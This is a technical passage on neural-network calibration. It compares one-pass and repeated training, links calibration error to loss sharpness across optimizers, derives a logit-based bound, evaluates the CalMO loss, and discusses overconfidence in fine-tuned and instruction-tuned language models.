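Carrell and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by training the same architecture in two ways. The small Vision Transformer described earlier was trained for 100 passes over 10,000 images and ended with a test ECE close to its test error. A second one was trained for the same number of steps, but on a million different images, each used once.

The one-pass model had a test ECE of at most about 0.05 throughout training. More data also makes a model more accurate, so comparing only the final models would be unfair. Carrell and colleagues therefore measured the one-pass model at the points in training when its test error matched the final errors of models trained repeatedly on 500 to 10,000 images. At equal error, the models trained repeatedly on the same images were much worse calibrated.

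The number of parameters was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. With fresh data, each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected log loss, and a network can't lower that loss by memorizing the noise in particular labels. With repeated data, the network can keep lowering the training loss after the expected loss has started to rise.

Carrell and colleagues claim that networks trained on log loss usually have a training-set ECE close to zero throughout training, and that the gap between training and test ECE is at most the gap between training and test error. This bound held throughout training for several architectures, including ResNets, DenseNets and MLP-Mixers.

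The second claim is almost automatic late in training, when ECE and error on the training set are both close to zero. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its test ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its test error. The claim is more informative earlier in training, when neither training ECE nor training error is close to zero, and in that period it is supported by experiments rather than proof.

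### Calibration and curvature during training

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* reports an exception to the first claim. Morosini and co-authors trained a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units each on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Its training ECE started low, rose, and then fell again as the network fitted its labels.

The peak coincided with a peak in sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Sharpness was estimated using the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the matrix of second derivatives. Sharpness typically rises during training until gradient steps begin to overshoot, a state called the edge of stability.

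The study compared five optimizers, each at four learning rates. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches, AdamW is Adam with weight decay, and SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The table shows the average correlation between ECE and sharpness during training.

| Optimizer | Correlation on training data | Correlation on test data |
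|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

A second calibration measure, which uses no bins, gave similar correlations. But two quantities that both rise and fall during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. For Muon on test data, the correlation varied so much between learning rates (standard deviation 0.28) that its sign is uncertain.

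Their other experiments suggest that low sharpness does not itself produce good calibration. SAM kept sharpness lower than SGD did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar level. BulkSGD, which removes the part of each gradient along the directions of greatest curvature, had a much lower peak in training ECE even though its sharpness sometimes rose into the thousands. Muon also had a lower peak without staying in flat regions.

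Muon's training ECE fell almost to zero while its test ECE stayed high. The paper describes this as severe overconfidence and attributes it to the unusually large signed logits that Muon produces on training examples. However, Muon had a lower test ECE than SGD (0.065 compared with 0.081) on a larger network in the same paper, a 20-layer ResNet trained with log loss.

The small network behaved differently when trained on squared loss. It was severely underconfident, and its training ECE stayed high, because its outputs were passed through a softmax. A perfect fit gives the correct class an output of 1 and the other nine an output of 0, which the softmax turns into a confidence of e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.23. The same outputs would have a training ECE of zero if they were read directly as probabilities. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* attributes the underconfidence to squared loss not being proper, but squared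 loss is proper.

### A bound that depends on the signed logits

To explain why ECE and sharpness move together, Morosini and co-authors bound both by the same quantity. Let K be the number of classes and m the signed logit of an example. Then, for any network and any distribution of data,

ECE ≤ (K − 1)·E[e^(−m)].

The proof has three steps.

1. By the triangle inequality, ECE is at most the average gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.
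2. For each example, this gap is at most 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. If the prediction is right, the two are equal. If it is wrong, the confidence belongs to another class and is at most 1 − p.
3. The ratio of each other class's probability to p is at most e^(−m). There are K − 1 other classes, so 1 − p is at most (K − 1)e^(−m).

Sharpness has a similar bound, 2C²(K − 1)·E[e^(−m)], where C limits how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. Once a network has fitted all its training labels, growing logits therefore drive the training ECE to zero, and the sharpness too if C stays bounded.

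The bound is much less informative on test data. Every misclassified example has a negative m and contributes more than 1 to the average, so the bound exceeds K − 1 times the test error. With ten classes, the bound is above 1 whenever the test error is above 11 per cent, which makes it uninformative because ECE cannot exceed 1. The paper's ResNets all had test errors above that level.

Even perfect probabilities do not make the bound small. With two classes and the true probability η, the average of e^(−m) at an input is

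η·(1 − η)/η + (1 − η)·η/(1 − η) = 1.

With two classes, e^(−m) is the exponential loss from the section on boosting, so its average is smallest at half the true log-odds. If the true probability η is 0.9, minimizing this average would give a predicted probability of 0.75. A smaller bound on new data therefore doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

### A margin-aware loss

CalMO, a training loss proposed in the same paper, is meant to keep the signed logit large in a neighbourhood of each training input, not only at the input itself. It adds two penalties to log loss. One penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities under a small perturbation of the image, chosen to raise the loss. The other penalizes the squared gradient of the signed logit with respect to the input.

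In the linear case, the signed logit is y(w·x) and its gradient with respect to x is yw, so the second penalty is ‖w‖². This is a ridge penalty, which keeps the logits finite. This may explain part of CalMO's effect better than the bound does.

The experiments used a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps. The table gives the average test ECE over three runs, measured at the step with the best validation loss. It includes label smoothing and focal loss, a version of log loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

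| Optimizer | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.017 |

CalMO gave a lower ECE than log loss for every optimizer, without reducing accuracy. The improvement was largest for Muon, while for SAM it was within the variation between runs. Focal loss did better than CalMO with SGD and slightly better with AdamW, but it was the worst choice with SAM. Changing the optimizer had as large an effect as changing the loss. SAM with log loss had an ECE of 0.020, about the same as Muon with CalMO.

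Each penalty also reduced ECE on its own. With SGD, the gradient penalty alone lowered it to 0.053, slightly below the ECE with the full CalMO loss. With Muon, the two penalties separately gave 0.046 and 0.052, and together they gave 0.019. These results come from one small network and one data set, and the penalty strengths were not tuned.

### Language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so pretraining on log loss is classification with a very large number of classes. If the model trains on most of its text about once, it resembles Carrell and colleagues' one-pass model and has little opportunity to memorize individual labels. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs resembles their repeated training. If a question has several good answers but the dataset contains only one, enough repetition pushes the model's probability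 for that answer towards 1.

Some evidence from fine-tuning fits this account. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) describes experiments with the language model Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. When the training questions were mostly ones the model could already answer, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising and its calibration error grew. When it was trained on questions it could not yet answer, accuracy and confidence rose together. Plausibly, the model had little left to learn from the familiar questions, so further training mainly enlarged its logits.

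*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked the prediction rejection ratio of language models over ten epochs of fine-tuning and found large changes from one epoch to the next. This ratio measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Multiplying all confidences by the same positive factor would leave it unchanged, so the changes don't show whether the models became overconfident.

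Overconfidence after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, is harder to interpret. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuning made models more overconfident in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. Memorizing answers would not obviously be enough to cause overconfidence in those languages, but a general increase in the size of the logits could.

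*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models, and attributes this to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Here the models were asked to state their confidence. A stated confidence is itself a generated answer, so it need not match the model's token probabilities. The paper also tests whether a model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented by the user. Logit growth alone would not predict such a difference.

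Post-training often includes training on human preferences, which can cause overconfidence without any repetition. A common method maximizes a reward r, learned from people's choices between answers, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The best probability of an answer a is then proportional to

p₀(a)·e^(r(a)/β),

where p₀(a) is its probability under the starting model. Suppose that the starting model correctly gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that people prefer the first strongly enough to make its reward higher by 2β. Its probability rises to about 0.95, although it is still right only 70 per cent of the time. More data would not correct this, because the reward measures preference rather than how often an answer is right.

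The four studies give only partial evidence about repeated fitting, because a base model and its instruction-tuned version differ in training data, objective and number of passes. Isolating the effect of repeated passes would require fine-tuning the same model on the same kind of examples with the same loss, once with fresh examples throughout and once with many passes over a small set, as Carrell and colleagues did for images.
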